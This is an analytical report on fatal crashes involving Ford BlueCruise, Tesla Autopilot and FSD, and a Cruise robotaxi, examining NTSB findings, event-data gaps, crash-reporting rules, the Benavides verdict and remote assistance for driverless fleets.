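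In November 2024 investigators tested this at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted a similar car to match the photograph and asked a man to hold a phone above the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the system classified his gaze correctly. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see a phone between the driver's face and the windscreen. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but not what the driver's eyes are focused on.

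The test showed that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, but it did not prove that she did. The match was also imperfect, because the man was three inches taller than her. Phone records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time of impact, but investigators could not check the phone for other activity, such as browsing. She had also drunk enough that she could have missed a stopped car while looking straight at it. Whichever explanation is right, an investigator cannot treat an "attentive" entry in this system's log as proof that the driver was watching the road.

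### What each module recorded

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Who supplied or decoded the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module, which contains the event data recorder | 5 seconds of speed, pedals and steering; emergency braking on but not triggered | The same | Police |
| Driver monitoring module | 5 seconds of gaze before impact; one photograph | The same | Ford, using a special tool from the supplier |
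| BlueCruise module | Nothing | 2 seconds of system status and detected vehicles before impact; six small road images | Ford |
| Telematic One: continuous driving data sent to Ford | Part of the trip, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | No part of the trip | Ford |
| Telematic Two: attention alerts sent to Ford | Two alerts; data end 6 seconds before impact | One alert; data end 23 seconds before impact | Ford |
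| 911 Assist: automatic emergency call | No call | Call begun 2 seconds after impact, with no BlueCruise status | Ford |

The police could read only the airbag module. Its data showed whether the driver had switched off emergency braking or the system had not detected a reason to brake, but American rules do not require the module to record this. It did not show whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB says that neither it nor the police could have found that out without Ford's help. Ford appears to have cooperated fully.

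The most serious failure was the empty BlueCruise module in San Antonio. It should have held images of the road and a record of whether the sensors had detected the Honda, and with what confidence. Ford suggested that the module had lost power in the crash. Police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so the car still had some power, and investigators never found out why the module was empty. They also could not read the module behind the centre screen, which might have shown whether the driver had switched on the automatic emergency call.

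In Philadelphia the BlueCruise module worked, but it recorded only two seconds of data, too little to show when the Genesis had pulled out of the lane. If the Genesis had blocked the driver's view until shortly before the recording began, even a sober, attentive person at 72 mph might have had only two or three seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that she had enough opportunity to avoid the crash. That conclusion would be better supported for a driver at 45 mph, who would have had a clear view for up to 7.9 seconds, compared with about 5 at 72 mph.

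Ford never designed the car to record data about the speed-limit function or whether a forward collision warning reached the driver. In the Philadelphia crash, the system requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to help, and nobody knows whether it sounded.

### The crash-reporting order

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, from the driver's post on a forum for Mach-E owners that Ford staff monitor. It obtained the police report the next day and notified NHTSA. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called. Two days before that call, a state police officer had asked the NTSB whether it had any experience with BlueCruise. The car in the Philadelphia crash had dialled 911 automatically, but the call took seven minutes to connect, and the state police did not know about it.

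Ford had to notify NHTSA under Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation. According to the NTSB, a Level 2 crash must be reported if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the original window as running from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. At the time of the Ford crashes, manufacturers had one day to report a death after learning of it. The third amended version of the order, which NHTSA says took effect on 16 June 2025, allows five days for every report.

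The 30-second window prevents a manufacturer from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system disengaged just before impact. A case like the Xiaomi crash, in which the driver had taken over a few seconds earlier, would count. But a crash can also qualify even if the automation had no part in causing it.

The order requires manufacturers to report only the crashes they know about, and no rule obliges them to find out about others. Ford's telematics did not transmit airbag deployments, so Ford could miss a serious crash. At most two of its 35 reports up to December 2025 came from telematics. Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the Level 2 total, and learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics. Nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB considers it likely that many crashes never reach the database, because more than half of the 2023 cars from nine large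 manufacturers other than Tesla had lane centring.

Ranking manufacturers by these totals would penalise the one that is best at detecting its own crashes. The totals also do not account for how many cars each company has sold or how far people drive them with the system on. NHTSA acknowledges that in some older entries, companies reported Level 2 systems as higher automation, or higher automation as Level 2.

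The other gap is in the evidence needed to tell whether the system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash, and so whether the crash falls within the reporting window. In 2024, NHTSA amended its event data recorder rule to extend the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, but still did not require automation data. Even if it had, the recording would cover only two-thirds of the window. In San Antonio, a 20-second record of alerts would have included the one 8 seconds before the crash but missed the one at 29 seconds.

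The NTSB first asked for automation data in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. NHTSA later planned a step towards requiring this data, but dropped the plan in 2025.

### Causes, recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, and listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. It blamed the Philadelphia crash on impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, distraction, probably by a phone, and overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It found that the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed management properly with BlueCruise contributed to that crash.

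The attention timer appears in neither statement, although the NTSB found separately that it "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction". Leaving it out seems too lenient on the design in the San Antonio crash, where the timer permitted exactly what the driver did in the last five seconds. The omission is fairer in the Philadelphia crash, because the driver was well over the alcohol limit and might have crashed in any car.

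The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. It made six recommendations, three of them to NHTSA:

- New cars with Level 2 systems should automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- Their event data recorders should store whether the system was available and engaged, any refusal to activate, the alerts given to the driver, and system faults.
- Their driver monitoring should detect repeated short glances away and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.

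It asked Ford to make the same improvements to its driver monitoring, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to reduce how far the car may exceed the speed limit. These requests cover new vehicles, so existing cars would keep the old timer unless Ford chose to update them. The remaining recommendation was for the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

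Ford told CNN, in a report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. Apart from the unexplained gap in the San Antonio recording, the statement is consistent with the evidence, but it does not address whether the design itself was adequate. The cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles at those speeds, and the timer to accept a 0.2-second glance. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, equipment can work as its maker intended and still depend on people to respond in ways that many will not.

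The evidence that Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than they cause is weak. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking.

Better emergency braking would help even when the driver is not looking. A 2024 NHTSA standard requires new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day or night, and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. At that speed, people in the struck vehicle would very probably survive.

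The original deadline for most vehicles was 1 September 2029. Perez (2026) reported in November, in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, that NHTSA had proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", while the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary.

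Another company's system has this problem too. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their own cars. The investigation followed five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

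## Tesla: two crashes in which the driver pressed the accelerator

Unlike the BlueCruise crashes, in which nobody braked or steered, two fatal Tesla crashes happened while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla argued both times that the driver had overridden the system. On 25 April 2019 a Model S ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 went straight on at a junction in Katy, Texas, at over 70 mph and broke through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

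### What the accelerator overrides

The Key Largo car had Autopilot, which combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (speed and following distance) with Autosteer (lane centring). The Katy car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also makes turns, stops at signs and follows a route through a town. Tesla classes both as Level 2.

Tesla's *Autopilot Features* describes pressing the accelerator as a temporary override of the set cruising speed; Autopilot continues to steer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the most detailed account, setting out what both sides in the Key Largo lawsuit accepted. Autopilot stayed engaged with the pedal 20% down, and cruise control resumed once the driver let go. While the driver pressed the pedal, the car therefore kept steering itself, but cruise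 control would not slow it for traffic. The dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake after six seconds of override, but the message was only visual, so a driver looking at the floor would miss it.

Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists three ways for a driver to disengage FSD: pressing the brake, pressing a button on the steering wheel, or steering. It does not list pressing the accelerator, and it suggests pressing it lightly to "assist" the system when it fails to move off properly from a stop sign or traffic light. While FSD is engaged, the words "Self-Driving" appear in blue on the touchscreen. The page describes no special message for a driver who overrides the speed, and does not explain whether FSD keeps steering if the driver presses the accelerator to the floor.

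| Driver's action | Autopilot, 2019 Model S | FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the accelerator | Driver sets the speed; lane centring continues, at least up to 20% pedal; cruise control will not brake | Driver sets the speed; not listed as a way to disengage |
| Turns the wheel firmly | Lane centring ends; cruise control continues | FSD disengages |
| Presses the brake | Cruise control ends | FSD disengages |

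Steering against Autopilot switched off its steering but left it controlling the car's speed, the opposite of what pressing the accelerator did. If the driver didn't notice, nobody was steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed an investigation of Autopilot, identified 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off lane centring without realising it while cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after lane centring switched off.

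Automatic emergency braking is separate from both systems, but the accelerator can override that too. According to an undated edition of Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual*, the car stops emergency braking if the driver pushes the accelerator from below 90% to above 90% during the braking. This lets a driver override braking triggered by a false alarm, but it also removes the last safeguard for a driver who has hit the wrong pedal. Tesla has since made one exception for automatic swerving on divided roads, which an FSD update added in September 2026. The accelerator has no effect during the swerve, according to Gear Live (2026).

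### Key Largo: 66 seconds without cruise-control braking

The driver was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph off motorways. The driver raised the speed to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, never more than 20% of the way down.

The control timeline below uses the court's order and the distances that Thadani and Siddiqui of *The Washington Post* reported from a video reconstruction shown to the jury. Times marked "about" assume a constant speed of 62 mph (27.7 metres per second).

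| Before impact | Event | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 72 s | Driver is already overriding cruise control, since the alert comes after six seconds of override | Autopilot | Driver |
| 66 s | Dashboard alert: cruise control will not brake | Autopilot | Driver |
| About 11 s | Junction in clear view from 1,000 feet (305 m) | Autopilot | Driver |
| Not stated | Driver drops his phone and reaches down for it | Autopilot | Driver |
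| About 1.9 s | Car detects the Tahoe, 170 feet (52 m) away | Autopilot | Driver |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and records no cause | Nobody | Driver |
| About 1.3 s | Car detects a pedestrian, 116 feet (35 m) away | Nobody | Driver |
| 0 | Car hits the Tahoe | Nobody | Driver |

The car also detected a stop sign, the line at the junction and the end of the drivable road. It gave no audible warning and did not brake, although its collision warning and emergency braking could both operate at speeds up to 90 mph. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. The plaintiffs' engineering expert did not conclude that it should have activated.

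A warning when the car detected the Tahoe would probably have come too late, because even an average Level 2 driver needs about two seconds to act and this one had his head down. Full automatic braking at detection could in theory have stopped the car just short of the Tahoe, since a car doing 62 mph stops in 48 metres at 8 m/s². Braking slightly later would still have made the impact much slower.

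It is less clear what the driver believed. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up. The court treated it as undisputed that he did not brake before the impact. He later testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, but thought a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked car. The two beliefs are compatible, but the second is dangerous when the driver has just switched off cruise-control braking by pressing the accelerator.

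His earlier drives gave Tesla some warning. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut down for the rest of a trip because he had ignored its attention alerts. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla's records included this pattern, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout and was one alert chime away from a second.

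### The verdict and the appeal

The woman's family and her boyfriend sued the driver, who settled, and then sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to the jury.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The manual warned that Autosteer was only for motorways and similar roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

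Tesla's case was that the driver alone caused the crash. He had accepted responsibility for driving and had admitted that nothing prevented him from avoiding the collision. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped a phone and reached for it even in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

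In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. The verdict required Tesla to pay about $243 million. According to Tesla's motion to overturn it (Tesla, 2025), $200 million of this was punitive damages and $42.3 million was compensation, which implies total compensation of just under $130 million across both parties. Less than a fifth of what Tesla owes is therefore compensation for its share of the fault. Tesla argued that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, or at most three times the compensation it has to pay.

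In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Florida's attorney general has filed a brief on Tesla's side, according to the electric-car news site Electrek.

Business groups have also supported Tesla, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The brief argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three missing features were not standard, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The last point has some merit, since Ford and Uber withheld braking for similar reasons. But the brief also says the driver was steering with one hand and had overridden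 "every safety feature" of the car. The facts both sides accepted in the trial court do not support this. Autopilot was steering until 1.65 seconds before impact, and the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

The argument about restricting Autopilot to certain roads also looks weaker than the brief suggests. The car was already limiting its speed to 45 mph because it was not on a motorway, so it could distinguish the roads that Autosteer was meant for. Tesla chose to use that information to cap the speed instead of blocking Autosteer. Blocking it would not have stopped the driver from speeding or dropping his phone, but he would have had to steer, and people who know they are steering may be less likely to look at the floor.

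### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

The reconstruction of the last two seconds came from a file called a collision snapshot, which contained what the car's cameras had detected. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened to the file.

Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, all of which was routine. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. The technician gave the investigator some data and said it was corrupted. The technician also attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla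 withdrew that testimony after finding contrary evidence, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

Switching on such a computer can start a software update, which might overwrite deleted files that are still recoverable. In 2024, Tesla proposed powering it up to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas, objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy. Within minutes, he found the relevant data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

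Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of one of its engineering managers that somebody had probably acted to delete the server copy. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" and said the company had no reason to hide a file that helped its defence. The plaintiffs' lawyers believed Tesla had concealed the data deliberately. Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent but ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

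Both sides then used the file. The plaintiffs cited it as evidence that the car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian, planned a path through them and given no warning. Tesla argued from the same data that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time. The detections give little support to that argument because they came less than two seconds before impact. The 1,000 feet of clear road is stronger evidence for it. In its motion after the trial, Tesla argued that the evidence about the missing data was prejudicial and justified a new trial. That evidence may well have influenced the jurors, but Tesla could have avoided the dispute by finding the file in 2019.

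### Katy: an account of passing out and a pedal at 100%

The Katy driver, aged 44, was delivering food. He told investigators that he last remembered being on Highway 6 with FSD driving, and that he then "passed out". Four days after the crash, Tesla said he had overridden FSD by fully pressing the accelerator and holding it down until the collision, Covering Katy News reported.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, supports the main part of Tesla's statement. The driver had engaged FSD. Data recovered from the car indicated that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100% before the crash, and that the car crashed at more than 70 mph, where the speed limit was 30 mph. It was daylight, the road was dry, and the street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right.

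Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. According to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he rolled through a stop sign, and within six seconds the accelerator was fully down and the car was travelling at 73 mph. He did not brake or try to turn away, and investigators found no mechanical fault. In mid-July he was still in jail because he had not posted a $150,000 bond, and his next hearing was scheduled for 10 August. The dead woman's daughter and son-in-law have sued him and Tesla.

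Some reports overstated the NTSB's finding. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* stated that the finding "clears" the FSD software in this crash. The board had not determined a probable cause and said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. According to Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, NHTSA is investigating separately, in one of 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver assistance over the past decade.

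Covering Katy News called the board's finding independent confirmation of Tesla's statement. The finding is independent in that a federal agency now supports the statement, but both rely on pedal data from the same car, so they are not separate measurements. Security cameras filmed the car's path, and their footage could be used to check its speed, though not what was pressing the pedal.

#### What the pedal data leaves open

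A reading of 100% is strong evidence that the driver's foot was on the accelerator and that the software did not choose the speed, but it does not show why his foot was there. Three explanations fit the published facts, and each needs different evidence to test it.

| Explanation | In favour | Against | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pressed the pedal on purpose | Searches on his phone for terms such as "Tesla FSD too timid" | No evident reason to keep accelerating towards a house | Cabin video; how he used the pedal at earlier stops |
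| He meant to brake | No braking; pedal held down | He has not described trying to brake | Steering effort and pedal movement just before the press |
| He was unconscious | His own account; no braking or avoidance | Tests negative for seizure, stroke and heart attack; he denied feeling ill earlier | Cabin video; attention alerts; further medical evidence |

Electrek (2026) argues for the second explanation. It suggests that FSD did something unexpected near the turn, and that the driver, whose feet were not over the pedals, reached for the brake, hit the accelerator and panicked. An override would then be a typical way for Level 2 driving to fail, not a defence for the manufacturer. *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), posted at Marquette University Law School, takes the opposite view, that flooring the accelerator is "active human control" and makes Katy quite unlike Key Largo.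 The two cases do differ, because a driver who knowingly presses the pedal 20% to go faster is in a different position from one whose pedal goes to the floor for unknown reasons. But calling the Katy driver's control "active" assumes that he meant to floor the accelerator, which is the point in dispute.

The phone searches suggest that the driver found FSD too cautious. That could explain why he might have pressed the accelerator at the stop sign, but not why the pedal went to the floor. Tesla's manual suggests pressing the accelerator lightly when the system hesitates. The medical tests are also limited, because an ordinary faint or a few seconds of sleep may leave nothing for a hospital to find.

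Investigators can check the driver's account against the car's record of attention warnings. FSD uses a cabin camera to monitor attention. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, the car is supposed to sound a continuous chime, turn on its hazard lights and stop. If he had been unconscious since Highway 6, the car should have recorded those warnings. If it recorded none, the monitoring may have failed, he may have lost consciousness only seconds before the crash and forgotten the minutes before it, or his account may be false.

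#### Who was steering

The headline of Condon's article describes the car as "being steered by a human". The preliminary report states that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not whether FSD was still steering. Autopilot would have continued to steer at a pedal position of 20%, and Tesla's manual does not list pressing the accelerator as a way to end FSD. Nobody has published evidence of what FSD's steering did at a pedal position of 100%.

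According to the charging documents, the car was supposed to turn left, but the steering wheel turned right. The NTSB reports that through traffic turns right at the final junction. The documents may refer to an earlier junction, or one account may be wrong. If the car was supposed to turn right, the wheel movement could have been FSD steering into the turn or the driver reacting to the house. Investigators could tell which from a record of the force on the wheel and the steering angle FSD was requesting.

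The car could not have made the turn at 73 mph, whoever was steering. Even if its tyres could provide a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², it would have needed a curve with a radius of about 130 metres, and the corner of a suburban street has perhaps a tenth of that. A driver who overrides the speed can therefore make the automated steering useless without switching it off. It would be accurate to log FSD as engaged to the end and also to log the driver as overriding it.

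### When Autopilot gave up in the last second

At Key Largo, Autopilot stopped controlling the car 1.65 seconds before impact. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation after other crashes, in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles and road maintenance trucks. In the sixteen of those crashes that NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before the first impact, on average.

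Hardly anyone can take over in that time, so the handover was useless to the driver. In the collisions with video, a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven collisions with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, which met Autopilot's test for attention even though they weren't paying enough attention. Nine received no attention alert until the last minute before impact, if they received one at all.

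The finding is an average, so it does not establish that Autopilot aborted in the last second in every crash. If it had aborted half a second before impact in fifteen crashes and eight seconds before in the sixteenth, the average would still be under one second. Fortune (2022) reported the figure correctly, but The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reported it as "at least 16 separate instances".

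It also doesn't show that Tesla programmed Autopilot to disengage so that the crash would be blamed on the driver. In some of the cases, emergency braking may have ended Autopilot's control. It intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes, and Tesla's current manual says that an emergency braking event can disengage FSD, so braking would have had the same effect on Autopilot if Autopilot worked the same way. Disengaging at the last second also wouldn't keep a crash out of the American figures, because the reporting window is 30 seconds.

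Anyone who reads only the status at impact would see Autopilot as off in a crash where it had been driving until half a second earlier. In Key Largo, they would also miss that the driver had been controlling the speed for over a minute.

NHTSA's larger review, published in 2024, found the same problem over a longer period. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Of 135 drivers whose response the agency could identify, 82% braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot very freely and had weak controls for keeping them engaged. Tesla had already issued a recall in December 2023, covering every model equipped with Autopilot, to strengthen those controls.

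### Stopped cars and blacked-out reports

In August 2026 Electrek began to match unexplained fatal crashes with Tesla's reports to NHTSA. In two of the crashes, a Tesla that had stopped on a highway was hit from behind and its driver died. On 6 October 2025 a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 pm. One lorry changed lanes to avoid it, but another hit it, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4*. On 31 October a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3, which had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am.

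Tesla's reports on the Florida and Arizona crashes both list the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. In both reports, Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the field for whether the car was within its approved operating area, calling them confidential business information. The Dutch regulator that approved FSD in April 2026 also sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

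The visible fields are compatible with very different events. The car may have braked for something that was not there. It may have stopped because the driver had ignored its warnings or collapsed, which is what Tesla's manual says it should do, although stopping in a live lane at night is dangerous. Or the driver may have braked to a halt. Braking would have turned the automation off, but the report could still list it as "engaged" if that field covers the same 30 seconds as the reporting rule. The first explanation would point to a software fault, the second to a poor choice of safe state, and the third to a driver's decision. The unredacted narrative would probably show which it was.

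In its report on a third crash, Tesla redacted the fact that was at issue in Katy. On 20 May 2026 a Model 3 ran off a street in Clute, Texas, and its driver died. Police thought he had probably had a medical episode, and nobody mentioned driver assistance until Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reported an entry that listed the system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 104 mph. Drivers can activate FSD only below 85 mph, and Electrek notes that neither of Tesla's systems would normally reach 104 mph on a street by itself. The driver may therefore have been pressing the accelerator, as in Katy, but the recorded speed could also be an error. According to Electrek, Tesla makes the same redactions in 99.9% of its crash reports.

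In the Katy case, Tesla made the position of the accelerator pedal public within four days, which helped the company's defence. The public report on the Clute crash does not give the pedal's position, which would show whether the driver or the software had set the speed. A competitor would probably learn little from this information, although Tesla may have a legitimate interest in keeping details of its software from competitors.

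## Cruise and Waymo: when the human is not in the vehicle

The Tesla drivers at Key Largo and Katy could override their cars from the driver's seat, but a robotaxi drives itself with nobody in that seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis in several American cities, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did so until late 2023. When one of these cars meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can contact a person in an office, possibly in another state or on another continent.

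### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, whereas a remote assistant only supplies information or advice while the car's software does the driving. Seven companies, including Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, wrote to US Senator Edward Markey describing what their remote staff do.

Waymo's letter gives the most detail. Its agents respond to requests from cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to a free agent trained for that type of question, such as whether the cabin is clean or which path to take round an obstacle. The agent answers within seconds and is then free for another request. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and it usually settles the question before the answer arrives. It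 can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

If the connection fails, Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over. If Aurora's lorries ask for help and nobody responds, they do something similar, such as leaving the motorway. Both designs depend on the vehicle finding a safe place to stop without help.

Tesla comes closest to remote driving. As a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a stationary robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

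According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet makes 400,000 trips a week, which is about 34 trips an hour for each agent on duty. Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States respond to collisions and deal with the police.

The companies also gave figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The table draws on their letters and on the follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on the seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

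| Company | One-way latency | Where remote staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Michigan |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | United States |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | United States |
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
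| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A car moving at 25 mph travels less than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 56 metres in the five seconds an agent might take to read the scene and reply. The agent's response time therefore matters much more than the delay caused by the distance to Manila, though neither matters much if the car is stationary while it waits.

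### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. It filed both reports with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The timeline below uses Exponent's times, except for the entry on the remote staff's connection, which comes from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a paper that merges the two reports' timelines. The software was driving the car throughout.

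| Seconds from impact | Event | What the software had registered | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph | Nobody will enter the robotaxi's lane | Not connected |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | A pedestrian, on and off | Not connected |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | Something in the road ahead | Not connected |
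| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | An impact on its side | Not connected |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops, for less than 0.1 seconds | Not yet in an acceptable stopping place | Not connected |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off, dragging her | Pullover under way | Not connected |
| Within 5 | Dragging continues | Pullover under way | Connected to video and sound |
| 5.8 | Robotaxi begins its final stop | Wheels turning at different speeds | Connected |
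| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops after about 6 metres, having reached 7.7 mph | No pedestrian | Connected |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Its findings about the robotaxi are hard to reconcile with each other. It calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided hitting her. Yet its summary says that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds before that braking point. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way.

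#### Why it pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop, which kept the car where it was, and a less drastic manoeuvre that moved it to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which the software worked out from the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand.

At that moment the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, recorded a side impact and selected the pullover. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no room to pull over further, but its map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly. It therefore drove on to find a better place to stop.

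According to Exponent, the failure to recognise her as a person did not affect this choice, because the software treated anything it hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, but, as with MCAS, a false reading triggered the action.

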